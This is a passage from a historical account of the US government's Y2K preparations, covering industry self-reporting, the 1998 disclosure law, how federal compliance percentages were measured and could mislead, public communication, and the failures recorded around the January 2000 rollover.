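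The survey data also affected at least one large schedule. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had planned to repair five fossil-fuel plants during maintenance shutdowns in November and December 1999. The plants accounted for about 26 per cent of its capacity, and any problem found in December would have left almost no time to correct it. After GAO raised the risk, the Authority worked out the cost of moving the shutdowns and brought three forward to June, including those at the two largest plants.

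GAO wanted the Energy Department to encourage state regulators to require full public disclosure by each utility. A department official agreed in general and said the department would raise the matter with state agencies. NERC preferred the existing arrangement. In its January report, it asked governments to let the industry manage its own work and warned that extra surveys would take people away from repairs.

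Utilities also shared technical findings and prepared for failures. More than a hundred companies, representing over 74 per cent of the power consumed in North America, joined the Electric Power Research Institute's programme for sharing information on embedded chips. For contingency planning, NERC suggested that utilities assume they would probably lose wired telephone and data lines and 10 to 15 per cent of generation. It scheduled a drill of backup communications for April 1999 and a near dress rehearsal of the rollover for 8 and 9 September.

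On 3 August 1999, in *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* (1999), NERC announced that more than 99 per cent of the critical elements of the American and Canadian supply systems were ready. This was its last quarterly report to the Energy Department, and it gave, about a month late, the assurance requested in the letter of May 1998.

These figures are open to question because GAO had not validated the earlier survey data, and the Senate committee compared self-reporting in general to letting students grade their own tests. The figures for nuclear plants had better checks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission audited 12 plants, had resident inspectors at every site, and required each plant to report its status by July 1999. For most other utilities, the Energy Department had to rely on what they reported.

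The working group's effect on repairs is even harder to determine. Utilities had begun to list and test their equipment early in 1998, before the department's letter, and the Tennessee Valley Authority changed its schedule in response to GAO's auditors. The group's clearer achievement was producing regular reports on the industry within a few months, when there had been none before.

### Why companies kept quiet

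Almost as soon as Koskinen started work, representatives of the finance and telecommunications industries came to tell him that their members' lawyers were advising against sharing Y2K information with competitors. The lawyers feared antitrust charges, and lawsuits if the information turned out to be wrong.

The first fear, of antitrust liability, was probably exaggerated. The Justice Department had already indicated that competitors who merely shared Y2K solutions would not break the antitrust laws, as Clinton noted in *Statement on Signing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998). But the department's view did not bind private plaintiffs, and companies that compete for customers rarely helped each other anyway.

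The fear of lawsuits was better founded. A company that tested a device and told others it was safe could face a claim if the device later failed, and a company that admitted a fault in its own product would give evidence to any customer who later sued. Seven of the ten energy companies in the Senate committee's 1998 survey reported legal or liability concerns. In a speech to the House, *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, Morella (1998) described a grocery store in Michigan that was already suing the maker of its cash registers because they rejected cards expiring in 2000. She also cited a Gartner Group estimate that companies had settled about 200 Y2K disputes out of court.

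This silence slowed repairs. Two companies with the same pump or switch each had to test it, and a company could not plan around a supplier that refused to discuss its progress.

The administration sent Congress a bill on 27 July 1998. Burton's *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act* attributes it to Koskinen and Jacob Lew of OMB. Koskinen thought there was no time for the usual hearings and floor debate, so the bill had to pass both houses by unanimous consent, and a single objection could stop it. Trial lawyers were among those who opposed any limit on liability. Koskinen told members of Congress that if they could do only one thing about Y2K, they should pass this bill.

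The Senate's original bill protected companies only for false statements they made unknowingly. Many companies also wanted protection for accurate statements, and 55 industry groups supported a rival House bill that offered it, according to FindLaw. The Senate added that protection to its own bill and passed it on 28 September. The House passed the bill on 1 October, according to the Congressional Record (1998), and Clinton welcomed the vote in a statement dated the same day, though Koskinen later remembered the vote taking place on a summer afternoon. Clinton signed the bill on 19 October 1998, a little over 14 months before 2000.

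### What the Act protected

The *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (U.S. Congress, 1998) dealt separately with inaccurate statements and accurate but damaging ones.

Suppose a utility told others that a relay had passed its date test, and the relay then failed. Anyone who sued the utility over the statement had to prove that it was material and that the utility knew it was false, intended to deceive, or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate. The proof had to be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than civil cases normally require. The law therefore protected honest mistakes, including those caused by ordinary carelessness. It covered both spoken and written statements. A company that repeated someone else's test result could protect itself by saying that it had not checked the result.

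Suppose the utility wrote, correctly, that its own billing system had a date fault. If it labelled the document a "Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure", an opponent in a civil suit could not use the document against it to prove the fault existed. This protection did not cover claims that a company had announced in advance that it would break a contract, and judges could lift the protection in cases of bad faith or fraud. Companies had 45 days to add the label to statements they had made since January 1996.

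The Act also exempted cooperation on Y2K from the antitrust laws until July 2001. Companies could work together to prevent failures and exchange information about them, but they still could not fix prices, divide up a market or boycott anyone.

Two further provisions helped the Council directly. The first let a federal agency designate a survey as a "special year 2000 data gathering request". The agency then could not disclose the answers to third parties or release them under the Freedom of Information Act, and nobody could use them in a civil suit, though an agency could still obtain the same facts through its other legal powers. The second exempted the working groups from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which regulates outside groups that advise the government. In return, the Council had to announce meetings in advance, publish the names of the groups' members and of those who attended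 each meeting, and encourage open meetings where feasible.

Under the Act, a company whose product failed on 1 January 2000 was as liable as before, so it still had good reason to repair the product. The Act did not require anyone to disclose anything, cover advertisements and sales offers to consumers, or limit regulators' powers to demand information, and it generally did not change contracts. Morella expected Congress to debate wider limits on liability in 1999, but she warned against giving companies "an easy out" if they had failed to do the work.

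### What changed after October 1998

The Council believed the Act led to more disclosure, and GAO repeated examples from the Council's final report. Several large telephone companies offered to share information with smaller ones that contacted them. Power industry leaders started regional conferences where local distributors discussed faults in embedded chips, testing methods and contingency plans. The president of the Information Technology Association of America said the Act let businesses work together more closely and solve problems faster. These results are plausible, but the people who reported them had wanted the law.

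The Act may also have increased participation in NERC's survey. The number of main power organisations taking part rose only from 144 to 155 between August and September 1998, then jumped to 188 in October, the month Clinton signed the Act. But NERC had published its first report in mid-September, and the publicity may have contributed as much to the increase. Some companies had also started sharing information before either house passed the bill. Koskinen publicly praised one such effort, by the computer services company EDS, on 17 September.

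Four months after the signing, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, whose chairman had introduced the bill, reported that disclosure was still poor, with few exceptions, and that associations had withheld many survey results from the public and from the committee itself. Companies still gave fear of litigation as a reason, along with fear of losing a competitive advantage. The Act had reduced the fear of litigation but not removed it, because companies remained liable for failures, and it could do nothing about the fear of losing an advantage.

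### Disclosure to investors

Securities law already required companies with publicly traded shares to tell investors about matters material to their business, and SEC staff issued bulletins explaining that this could include Y2K. But each company first judged for itself whether its problem was material. In the disappointing filings of March 1998, some companies left Y2K out entirely on the grounds that it did not threaten their business, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. A company could easily reach that conclusion if it had hardly begun to examine its systems.

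Senator Bennett's subcommittee called the SEC to a hearing in June 1998, and the SEC then published an interpretive release with further guidance. In February 1999 the special committee still found companies reluctant to report that they were behind. The October Act did not protect companies when investors sued under the securities laws over statements in SEC filings.

A utility could tell NERC that it was late without the public finding out, but a listed company had to tell investors under its own name and risk a fall in its share price, so it had less reason to be candid. Compulsion worked better where officials could examine the company themselves. Federal regulators inspected banks, savings institutions and credit unions, and by February 1999 had rated 95 per cent of them satisfactory for Y2K.

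### States and local governments

The working groups were weakest where there was no strong national association, or where the association's members were too numerous or too poor to act on its advice. State governments were the easiest of these to reach because there were only fifty, plus the territories. The Council and the National Governors' Association held meetings of state Y2K coordinators in July 1998, March 1999 and October 1999, with monthly conference calls in between. Koskinen invited every state to send its coordinator, partly because a state without one would have to appoint one quickly or be seen to have no plan.

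The states ran ten major federal programmes, including food stamps and child support enforcement, so federal agencies had a direct interest in the states' readiness. The Agriculture Department hired a contractor to visit some states and territories and help with testing and contingency plans. But the Senate committee reported in February 1999 that several states were not prepared to deliver critical services such as benefit payments.

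By August 1998, Virginia, New Hampshire, Hawaii and Georgia had passed laws giving themselves immunity from claims over Y2K failures, according to LLRX's *Is the Good Samaritan Too Late for Y2K* (1998). These laws protected public money but also removed one reason to finish repairs on time.

Counties and towns were much harder to reach. The Senate committee worried most about their emergency telephone lines and other emergency services. Koskinen attended the monthly management meetings of the mayor of Washington and went to 23 public meetings around the country where local utilities, banks and officials discussed their preparations. This helped the places he visited, but he could not do the same for every local government.

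### Small firms

Small firms posed the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Senate committee cited a survey in which more than 40 per cent of 14 million small businesses did not plan to act. The committee also reported that more than 90 per cent of doctors' offices had yet to address the problem. Many owners had more immediate worries, and few had anyone on staff who could check a program.

The Council responded mainly with publicity. It launched National Y2K Action Week on the day Clinton signed the Act, and the Small Business Administration, the Commerce Department and other agencies held events at their local offices during the week. More than 160 national organisations joined them. The Act required the government to run a website that directed small firms, consumers and local governments to existing advice. Agencies that already dealt with small firms could do more. The Health Care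 Financing Administration, for example, contacted about 1.2 million Medicare providers directly, which it had never done before.

Chemical plants were the most worrying case because a small firm could do serious harm. In February 1999, Gerald Poje of the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works. He said that 85 million Americans lived, worked or played within five miles of some 66,000 facilities that handled hazardous chemicals. The Board had not heard of any single date fault that could cause a catastrophe, and it thought a catastrophe was unlikely at large companies. It could not judge the risk at small and medium-sized plants, but it suspected that too little was being done there. It also found that federal agencies had no specific plans to close the gaps in their work.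 Clinton had created the Council about a year before the testimony, and its members had put chemical companies on their original list.

### Other countries

The February 1998 order had told agencies to raise awareness of Y2K among their foreign counterparts and arrange international cooperation on it. The State Department led a working group on international relations, and some agencies also used their own international contacts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, drafted a resolution for the September 1998 conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency asking member states to report what they were doing about Y2K.

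Koskinen visited the United Nations in the spring of 1998, but by summer he had concluded that the UN would not take on the problem by itself. With help from Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador to the UN, he arranged a meeting of national Y2K coordinators in New York that December. A committee of 12 coordinators from around the world organised the meeting so that it would not look like a purely American project. Koskinen had hoped for about 30 countries and later recalled that 100 came. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) put the number at over 120. The delegates asked to meet again to compare progress and discuss contingency plans, and 170 countries attended the second meeting in June 1999.

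The December meeting also led to the Center's creation in February 1999. The Center operated under a UN working group and the World Bank funded it, but it was not formally part of either organisation. This gave it enough standing to deal with governments without waiting for the UN's or the Bank's procedures. Koskinen sat on its steering committee. Like the Council, the Center had no power to order repairs and worked mainly by putting people in touch and passing on information. It sent bulletins about every ten days to more than 400 correspondents in over 170 countries and organised 45 regional conferences.

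Money was a greater obstacle for poorer countries than for the American government. The Center reported that richer countries gave them more than $100 million in direct aid for Y2K projects and that the World Bank lent another $169 million. In the month the Center opened, the Senate committee cited a Gartner estimate that Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, two of America's largest oil suppliers, were 12 to 18 months behind the United States. With less than 11 months left, countries that far behind did not have time to repeat the American search for faulty chips from the beginning. The Center could help them most by sharing the results of other countries' tests, which showed where serious faults were likely in power plants, telephone systems and factories.

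## How progress was measured and reported to the public

The Council needed to know which agencies and industries were behind so that it could press them. It tracked federal agencies through their reports to OMB, letter grades from Stephen Horn's House subcommittee, and GAO audits. For the rest of the country, it relied mostly on surveys that industries ran themselves.

### Reports to OMB

From 15 May 1997, the 24 largest agencies reported to OMB every three months. Each agency gave the number of its mission-critical systems, how many were compliant, its progress in repairing the others, and what the work would cost. OMB summarised the reports for Congress and set a deadline for each stage of repair. In late 1997 it brought forward the final deadline, by which every repaired system had to be tested and in use, from November 1999 to March 1999. This would give agencies nine months to find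 remaining faults in normal operation.

The agencies supplied these figures, but OMB judged whether the figures were credible. It looked for missed targets, unrealistic schedules and sudden changes from earlier reports, and placed each agency in one of three tiers. In November 1997, OMB put seven agencies in Tier 1, the lowest, because they had shown too little evidence of adequate progress.

A bad rating had consequences. OMB had announced that agencies' 1999 funding for other computer projects would depend on their Y2K progress. From June 1998, it required monthly plans and progress reports from every agency in Tier 1 or Tier 2, and Koskinen began attending management meetings at the Tier 1 departments. On 2 September 1998, Vice President Al Gore met the heads and senior officials of the seven agencies then in Tier 1, according to OMB's *6th Quarterly Report* (1998).

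The monthly plans showed that many agencies intended to finish a large number of systems in the last month before the deadline. This worried OMB because computer projects often run late. In August 1998, the Secretary of Defense warned that the owners of some systems might lose their computer funding from October if they could not show progress. Route Fifty's *10 to miss Y2K deadline* (1999) reported that by February 1999 only the Agency for International Development and the Departments of Health and Human Services and Transportation were still in Tier 1.

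### What the compliance percentage measured

The main federal measure was the share of mission-critical systems that agencies declared compliant. It rose from 21 per cent in May 1997 to 99.9 per cent in December 1999. Agencies counted a system as compliant if they had tested it, were using it, and expected it to handle dates correctly through the change of century. The figure included repaired systems, replacements, and systems that had never had a fault.

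The share also depended on how many systems were on the list. Suppose an agency lists 100 mission-critical systems, of which 40 are compliant. Its share is 40 per cent, and several things could change it:

| What the agency does next | Compliant | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs 10 faulty systems | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Replaces 10 faulty systems with compliant ones | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Retires 20 faulty systems | 40 | 80 | 50% |
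| Reclassifies 20 faulty systems as not mission-critical | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Discovers 10 more faulty systems | 40 | 110 | 36% |

Repairing a system removes the fault, but replacing it does so only if the new system arrives on time. The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *The Year 2000 Problem* (1998) called replacement a high-risk strategy because the government did not usually install new systems on schedule. In June 1998 GAO found that OMB, the Council and Congress all had too little information to judge how the replacements were going. Retiring a system is safe if nobody needs it. Reclassifying one changes only the paperwork and leaves the faulty system running. An agency that searches harder and finds more faults, however, reports a worse figure.

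All of these things happened, and the total moved a good deal:

| Date | Mission-critical systems | Share compliant |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 7,649 | 21% |
| August 1997 | 8,562 | 19% |
| November 1997 | 8,589 | 27% |
| February 1998 | 7,850 | 35% |
| May 1998 | 7,336 | 40% |
| May 1999 | 6,190 | 93% |
| December 1999 | 6,175 | 99.9% |

The first count comes from Government Executive's *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (1997) and the others from OMB's reports. The share of critical systems that were compliant fell in the summer of 1997 because agencies added about 900 systems to the list while the number of compliant ones hardly changed. In the spring of 1998, according to OMB's *5th Quarterly Report* (1998), senior managers reconsidered which systems were critical, and the list shrank by 514. The 2,914 systems that were compliant in May would have made up 37 per cent of February's longer list,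 so the shorter list may account for about half of that quarter's rise in the share.

The Defense Department made the largest cut, reducing its list of mission-critical systems needing repair from 3,695 in August 1997 to 2,915 in February 1998. Government Executive (1998) reported that the whole reduction came from reclassification. Civilian agencies reclassified another 470 systems. A member of Horn's staff called this "a bit suspicious".

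There were also good reasons to shorten the lists. The department's inspector general found that six of its components classed all their systems as mission-critical, while three classed fewer than 10 per cent that way. The list included video conferencing alongside logistics systems, and the Defense Science Board (1998), a panel of outside advisers to the department, thought that asking "so what?" about each failure could cut it to a tenth of its length or less. A shorter list would let programmers start with the systems that mattered most, but it would also raise the department's score before they had repaired anything.

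The Board's figures also show that an early compliance percentage was a poor measure of repair work. In the third quarter of 1997, the Defense Department counted 672 of its 3,143 mission-critical systems, or 21 per cent, as compliant. It had finished only 37 of the 2,140 that needed repair, so most of the compliant systems had probably never needed it.

The percentage of mission-critical systems an agency had finished did not reflect the systems' size or importance. The Agency for International Development had only seven such systems, so each one it finished added about 14 percentage points. The Social Security Administration counted individual program modules until late 1997, then switched to counting whole systems.

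These flaws matter less for the final figure than for the earlier ones. The list was 2,414 entries shorter in December 1999 than at its peak. If every missing system had still been faulty, the true share would have been 72 per cent instead of 99.9. But some of those systems were no longer in use, and agencies had finished over 97 per cent of their non-mission-critical systems by then, according to OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999). The number of compliant systems on the list had risen from about 1,600 to 6,167. Agencies had done most of the work, though the percentage was a poor guide to their pace in 1998.

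### Horn's report cards

Horn issued his first grades in the summer of 1996, based on a survey of agencies. He found that only seven were preparing effectively and gave four of them an A, according to Route Fifty's *4 agencies earn A's on 2000 report card* (1996). Later grades drew mainly on the same quarterly reports that agencies sent to OMB, with follow-up work by the subcommittee's staff and GAO. The minority party's staff did not take part.

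The government as a whole received a D- in March 1998, an F in June and a D in September. Its grade rose to a C+ in February 1999 and a B- in June. In the last report card, in November 1999, 15 of the 24 agencies received an A or A-, as Government Executive (1999) reported. Only the Justice Department received a D, down from a C-.

A bad grade carried no penalty except publicity, but agencies noticed it. The Energy Department told GAO that prominent measures such as the report cards got senior managers' attention and improved performance. The State Department went from an F to an A- in four months in 1999, though the grade was not the only pressure on it, since OMB had also placed it in Tier 1 in September 1998.

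By March 1998, the Treasury's chief information officer, James Flyzik, thought the grades were no longer useful. In Route Fifty's *Flyzik to Horn* (1998), he argued that agencies were already concentrating on mission-critical systems and that the grades ignored their work on other systems, networks and connections with the states. Horn replied that the government was at least as far behind on the less important systems, so counting them would not necessarily help. The Treasury had just received a D, which may have influenced Flyzik's view, but he was right that the measure was narrow.

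Horn widened his grading criteria in June 1999 to include contingency plans, independent audits, telecommunications and embedded chips, and some grades then fell. Justice dropped from a B to a C because it had not started on any of the new criteria, according to Government Executive's *Agencies' systems pass Y2K test, but programs fail* (1999).

The forecasts that accompanied the grades were too pessimistic. In October 1998, Horn's parent committee calculated that at the current rate only 66 per cent of mission-critical systems would be compliant by the March 1999 deadline. According to GAO (1999), the reported figure at the deadline was 92 per cent, although 11 agencies missed the deadline. Pressure from Congress and the White House may have made agencies work faster. But the committee had also assumed a steady pace, while many agencies had planned to finish much of their work just before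 the deadline. The compliant share rose by 13 percentage points in the six weeks before the deadline and by one point in the six weeks after it.

### Audits and independent verification

GAO's auditors examined how agencies managed the work as well as what they reported. In January 1998, they found that the Federal Aviation Administration had no central Y2K management, no complete list of its mission-critical systems, no overall repair strategy and no schedule. GAO could not order the agency to act, but its criticism went to Congress, and the agency responded by setting up a strong Y2K office. By September 1999, GAO judged the agency's progress excellent.

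Agencies had their own auditors too. The Defense Department's inspector general and the auditors of the military services issued more than 200 reports on Y2K, and the department called auditing a major factor in its success.

Independent verification was a more direct check, in which people who had not done a repair examined or tested the system again. All the large agencies had such programmes by May 1998, and reviewers soon found systems that agencies had wrongly declared compliant, while there was still time to fix them. OMB gave these discoveries as one reason its cost estimate rose from $5 billion to $5.4 billion that summer. By December 1999 the estimate was $8.38 billion.

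The checks made the compliance figures more trustworthy because they found mistakes, but they did not cover everything equally. In June 1999, OMB reported that agencies were verifying their results "to varying degrees". In OMB's final table of state-run programmes, the Departments of Labor and Health and Human Services could mark a state as compliant before it had finished independent verification.

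### From systems to programmes

The compliance percentage counted federal systems individually and left out the outside partners that many services depended on. A Social Security payment, for example, went from the agency to the Treasury, and then through either the Federal Reserve and the banks or the Postal Service.

OMB therefore turned in March 1999 to its high-impact programmes, which it had chosen for their direct effect on public health, safety or well-being. The final list had 43, each with a lead agency that had to identify the programme's partners, run whole transactions with them through their connected systems (end-to-end testing), and publicly demonstrate that the programme was ready before 30 September. OMB's *9th Quarterly Report* (1999) dropped the three tiers, since 14 of the 24 agencies had finished their mission-critical systems, and tracked each of the 410 unfinished systems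 individually.

Progress looked much worse under the new measure. In June 1999, when OMB reported that 93 per cent of mission-critical systems were compliant, Horn's subcommittee found that only two of the 43 programmes, Social Security and the National Weather Service, were fully ready. In September, Horn gave four departments failing grades for their programmes. According to Government Executive, the federal computers for these programmes were often ready, but those of state, local or private partners were not.

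Lead agencies missed the September deadline for most of the programmes. Dorobek reported in *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* that they had finished testing 17 of the 43 with outside partners by mid-October. By mid-December they had finished 30. Ten of the remaining 13 were the state-run programmes. The other three were the Indian Health Service, food safety inspection and public housing, where testing would continue into January 2000.

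The systems count had overstated readiness, but the programme count probably understated it, because a state-run programme counted as unready if even a few states had not finished. By December, 41 of the 55 states and territories were compliant in all ten of these programmes. Alabama, American Samoa, Guam and the Virgin Islands were furthest behind. Still, the programme count showed where people might not receive their benefits, which the figure of 99.9 per cent could not.

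### The Council's assessments of industry

No one had the authority to demand quarterly reports from every organization outside the federal government. In October 1998, the House committee complained that nobody knew how ready the country's electricity, telephone and water services were, and that the Council had released very little about what its working groups were doing. The Council published four assessments of the main sectors, the second in April 1999 and the last that autumn. They combined government reports with trade associations' surveys of their members.

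According to industry and government figures in the last assessment, 99 per cent of the electricity supply and 99.6 per cent of banks were ready. Koskinen was still worried about local government, health care, education, housing and small businesses. A survey on 1 October 1999 found that only half of the country's 2,700 emergency call centres were ready.

When a sector's results were bad, the Council could publicise them and encourage the laggards, but bad results did not lead to monthly reports or threaten anybody's budget. Singling out a company was difficult because the 1998 disclosure law kept individual survey answers confidential. The Council also promoted local public meetings called Y2K Community Conversations.

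Koskinen defended the surveys in testimony to Congress on 4 November 1999, published in International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). He said that most organisations had independent reviewers for their tests, that government audits of selected reports in industries such as electric power found no major discrepancies, and that confidentiality made companies more candid. He answered the complaint that companies were assessing themselves by saying that, if they had been cheating, they would all have claimed to be ready long before and avoided months of bad publicity.

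This is a good argument that lying was not widespread. It does less to rule out honest mistakes, which independent verification kept finding at federal agencies. It also does not cover organisations that never answered a survey. The electricity and banking figures deserved more trust than those for small firms or doctors' offices, which were inspected far less.

### Informing the public without causing a panic

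The Council wanted people to take Y2K seriously without overreacting. In January 1999, Koskinen told Congress that overreaction was in some ways the greatest challenge. Precautions could cause shortages even if every computer worked. If all drivers filled their tanks on the same evening, for example, stations could run out of petrol.

According to GAO, the Council believed that people would respond sensibly if they had access to information they trusted. It therefore decided to be open about its work and to publish good and bad results promptly. Flyzik, however, had asked what good it would do to create paranoia about banks or air traffic control, and had warned officials to be careful what they told the public.

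The Council published its assessments and ran a website and a free telephone line. In the autumn of 1999 it issued a booklet, *Y2K and You*, and a household checklist. It recommended keeping at least three days' food and water, about what people might need for a winter storm, and copies of important records. Koskinen asked people to prepare early so that they would not all go to the shops at once. He also told them to find out about their own banks, utilities and local governments, because national averages could not show whether a particular town was ready.

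The telephone line had received more than 100,000 calls by mid-April 1999 and averaged 15,000 a month, according to the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion (1999). The website averaged over 45,000 hits a week. These numbers do not show whether people believed what they learned, or whether it changed how much food they stored or cash they withdrew.

In his November testimony, after three quarterly assessments, Koskinen said that he still considered overreaction in some ways the greatest challenge. The theory depended on people trusting the figures, and evidently some did not, because he also rebutted the belief that self-reported figures were worthless. He also rebutted rumours that nuclear weapons would launch themselves and that the government planned to use Y2K to take control of key institutions.

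The theory was also never tested in the hardest case, bad news about a vital service shortly before the rollover. The worst federal figures came out in 1997 and 1998, before most of the Council's public campaign. By late 1999, the figures for electricity, banks and telephones were reassuring, and good results are easier to report candidly. The report on emergency call centres came closest to such bad news.

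The administration was willing to rely on its own figures. Some agencies had considered making January 2000 payments in December 1999 in case their systems failed, but by June 1999 the administration had decided that the payment systems were ready enough to make this unnecessary.

Clinton and Koskinen presented the final results to the public differently. Clinton said that Americans could have "full faith" that everything from air traffic control to Social Security payments would work. Koskinen, in a mid-December speech, still predicted some problems in health care, education, small businesses, local governments and other countries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999). He had already told Congress that New Year's Day would not be the final test, because faults might appear in billing and financial cycles well into 2000.

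## The date change, the failures that occurred and the closing of the Council

The Council's assessments of industry came out every few months, which was too slow for the rollover. If telephones or electricity failed somewhere on 1 January 2000, the government would need to know within hours and find out whether the same thing was happening elsewhere. In June 1999, *Executive Order 13127* (Clinton, 1999) created the Information Coordination Center to gather this information.

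### The Information Coordination Center

The order placed the Center in the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, but the Center worked for the Council's chair, who chose its director. The Council had announced the director, retired lieutenant general Peter Kind, on 23 April, more than seven weeks before the order. Most of the Center's staff, like the Council's, were on loan from agencies, but the Center could also hire staff and contractors.

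The Council's Y2K monitoring center cost $50 million and occupied a former Secret Service building a few blocks from the White House, according to Route Fifty's *Center will monitor global Y2K status*. About 30 people worked there in late 1999. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives the Council's estimate of the full staff as 175 to 200. The staff sat in groups by sector, each under a lead agency, such as the Federal Reserve for finance.

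Reports reached these desks mostly through networks that already existed. Eleven private organisations, many of them trade associations from the sector working groups, collected news from their industries. NERC, for example, reported on individual power organisations and had staff in the Energy Department's emergency centre. States reported through the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and GAO found that about 750 localities in 37 states and territories also reported. For other countries, the Center relied on American embassies, the armed forces, and a website where governments posted their status for the International Y2K Cooperation Center.

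From 28 December to 7 January, each organisation reported twice a day and whenever its status changed significantly. Every sector started at green, meaning normal. An organisation rated itself yellow if an incident of any kind had reduced its capacity or service, and red if the reduction was significant. Koskinen explained that green did not mean there were no faults, since some computers are almost always malfunctioning somewhere.

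A couple of hundred people could follow the whole country by concentrating on exceptions. However, a fault that left services running did not change the status colour. Kind encouraged organisations to describe smaller faults in a space for remarks, but he told GAO that their use of it was "mixed".

Under the order, the Center was only to help coordinate the restoration of critical systems if necessary. It did not make decisions, and agencies kept their own emergency powers. Many senior agency officials worked there over the rollover. The Senate committee thought their presence would have sped up communication in a national crisis, but no crisis occurred to test this.

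The reporting system had trouble in rehearsal. After two early tests, Koskinen acknowledged that some information had gone to the wrong places, and agency officials complained to Route Fifty that filing reports took longer than they expected. The Senate committee also mentions unspecified problems in the December 1999 exercises and a late start in organising the Center. GAO observed the system during the rollover and concluded that it generally worked as expected. Staff also investigated stories in the media and on the internet. For example, they asked the Food and Drug Administration about a reported fault in a hospital dispensing system and learned that the report was false.

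### Failures in the United States

New Zealand reached 2000 at 6 a.m. Washington time on 31 December, so the Center could watch other countries for 18 hours before midnight on the American east coast. But some military and aviation systems ran on Greenwich Mean Time, so their new year began at 7 p.m.

The most serious federal failure came shortly afterwards, when a ground station that processed data from a defence intelligence satellite system stopped working. The satellite was unaffected. According to GAO, the Defense Department switched to backup procedures that met its high-priority needs and had the station fully working again on 3 January. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000) reported that the Pentagon could read none of the data for three hours and then received only limited data for two days.

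A faulty repair may have caused the failure. This explanation comes from *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a software engineer who had led Deloitte's international Y2K services. Thomas apparently took it from an online forum on computer risks, so it is weaker evidence than the department's statements about how long the failure lasted. But it is plausible, since GAO's repair guide had warned that corrections could introduce new errors.

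Also at midnight Greenwich time, a system that warns of wind shear failed at eight airports, including Denver, Atlanta and LaGuardia. (Wind shear is a sudden change in wind that can endanger aircraft taking off or landing.) Technicians restarted the computers, which took five minutes at one airport and two hours and 12 minutes at the slowest. The Federal Aviation Administration had no backup for this system, and GAO noted that the failure could have affected flights if the weather had been severe. Ten minutes later, a separate weather display system began dating its data 2010, and 13 flight service stations did not receive proper updates until technicians fixed it about two hours later.

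Medicare's own computers caused less trouble than those of its partners. A bank that handled payments for six Medicare contractors could not receive the payments electronically, so the contractors sent diskettes by overnight mail until the bank corrected its software on 6 January. At least $50 million in payments to hospitals and nursing facilities arrived a day late. Doctors and other providers also submitted claims dated 1900 or 2099. By mid-February, contractors had received at least 50,475 of these claims from 872 submitters, according to GAO, and most came from providers that had not upgraded their systems. One contractor started correcting the dates itself, but the agency in charge of Medicare told it to stop because the providers had not agreed to the changes.

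Perhaps the most widespread failure also began with small organisations. More than 7,000 small merchants and mail-order firms had not installed an upgrade to their card-processing software, and the old version charged customers repeatedly for the same purchase, producing over 470,000 duplicate transactions. The vendor said it had told users in February 1999 that they would need the upgrade. Card companies refused to settle these merchants' transactions until they installed it, and more than 5,800 had done so by 19 January.

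These failures fit Koskinen's forecast that health care and small businesses would have problems.

State benefit systems did better than expected from the readiness figures. Eleven states and territories reported faults in the federal programmes they ran, but most were minor. Guam, one of the furthest behind in December, had not replaced its faulty systems in time, so it processed food stamps, Medicaid and several other programmes by hand. The table gives the other main cases that GAO described.

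| System | What went wrong | Time to repair | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon food stamps | Daily updates failed | Next business day | Backlog of records; no reported effect on operations |
| Oregon child support and family assistance | The system tracking programme data failed | By 7 January | Some payments a day late |
| Florida and Kentucky unemployment benefits | Telephone system could not process claims on 3 January from people with earnings in 1999 | 4 January in Florida, 7 January in Kentucky | About 100 people in Florida and fewer than 50 in Kentucky had to claim by post |
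| Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago | A link between its telephone service and a tax payment system failed | Overnight | About $700,000 in tax payments from 68 banks processed a day late |
| Navajo Nation police dispatch | Seven of eight servers failed | By 19 January | Staff dispatched officers manually |
| Louisiana Medicaid eligibility checks | System rejected 29 February as a date | About 10 hours | Other ways of checking were available; the state believed nobody lost services |

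Louisiana's system had a leap-year fault. Thomas notes that some programmers knew century years are normally not leap years but overlooked the exception for those divisible by 400, and that programmers who knew neither rule got 2000 right.

1 January 2000 was a Saturday, which helped to limit the damage. Agencies, banks and stock exchanges tested their systems over the weekend and corrected many faults before customers could encounter them. At the Energy Department's Oak Ridge site, staff tested a system for tracking nuclear material that did not normally run at weekends. One part of the system had begun naming files with four-digit years while another still expected two digits, so the two parts could not exchange files. Staff moved the data on magnetic tape until they had fixed the fault. The same kind of mismatch could arise between systems that two organisations had repaired separately.

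### Failures abroad

Some foreign failures happened before the date change. In Britain, about 5 per cent of the card terminals supplied by banks looked four working days ahead, so they were already handling dates in 2000 in the last week of December. They rejected valid cards until the suppliers largely fixed the problem on 30 December. Retailers claimed losses of $5 million, according to a news report that Thomas quotes.

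Several Japanese nuclear plants had faults in monitoring and data systems. One at the Shika plant affected weather monitoring. Grossman reports in *Y2K Came and Went* that computers at the Fukushima Number 2 plant reset their dates to February 2036. On 1 January, the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, announced in *No Immediate Y2K Implications for Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) that every country with nuclear plants had confirmed there were no incidents affecting safety.

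A power station in Kazakhstan lacked the money to replace its faulty systems, and its staff had controlled part of the process by hand since 1 January. The government reported that this was difficult because each generating unit had 250 devices. Sudan reported a two-day delay in communications between two banks.

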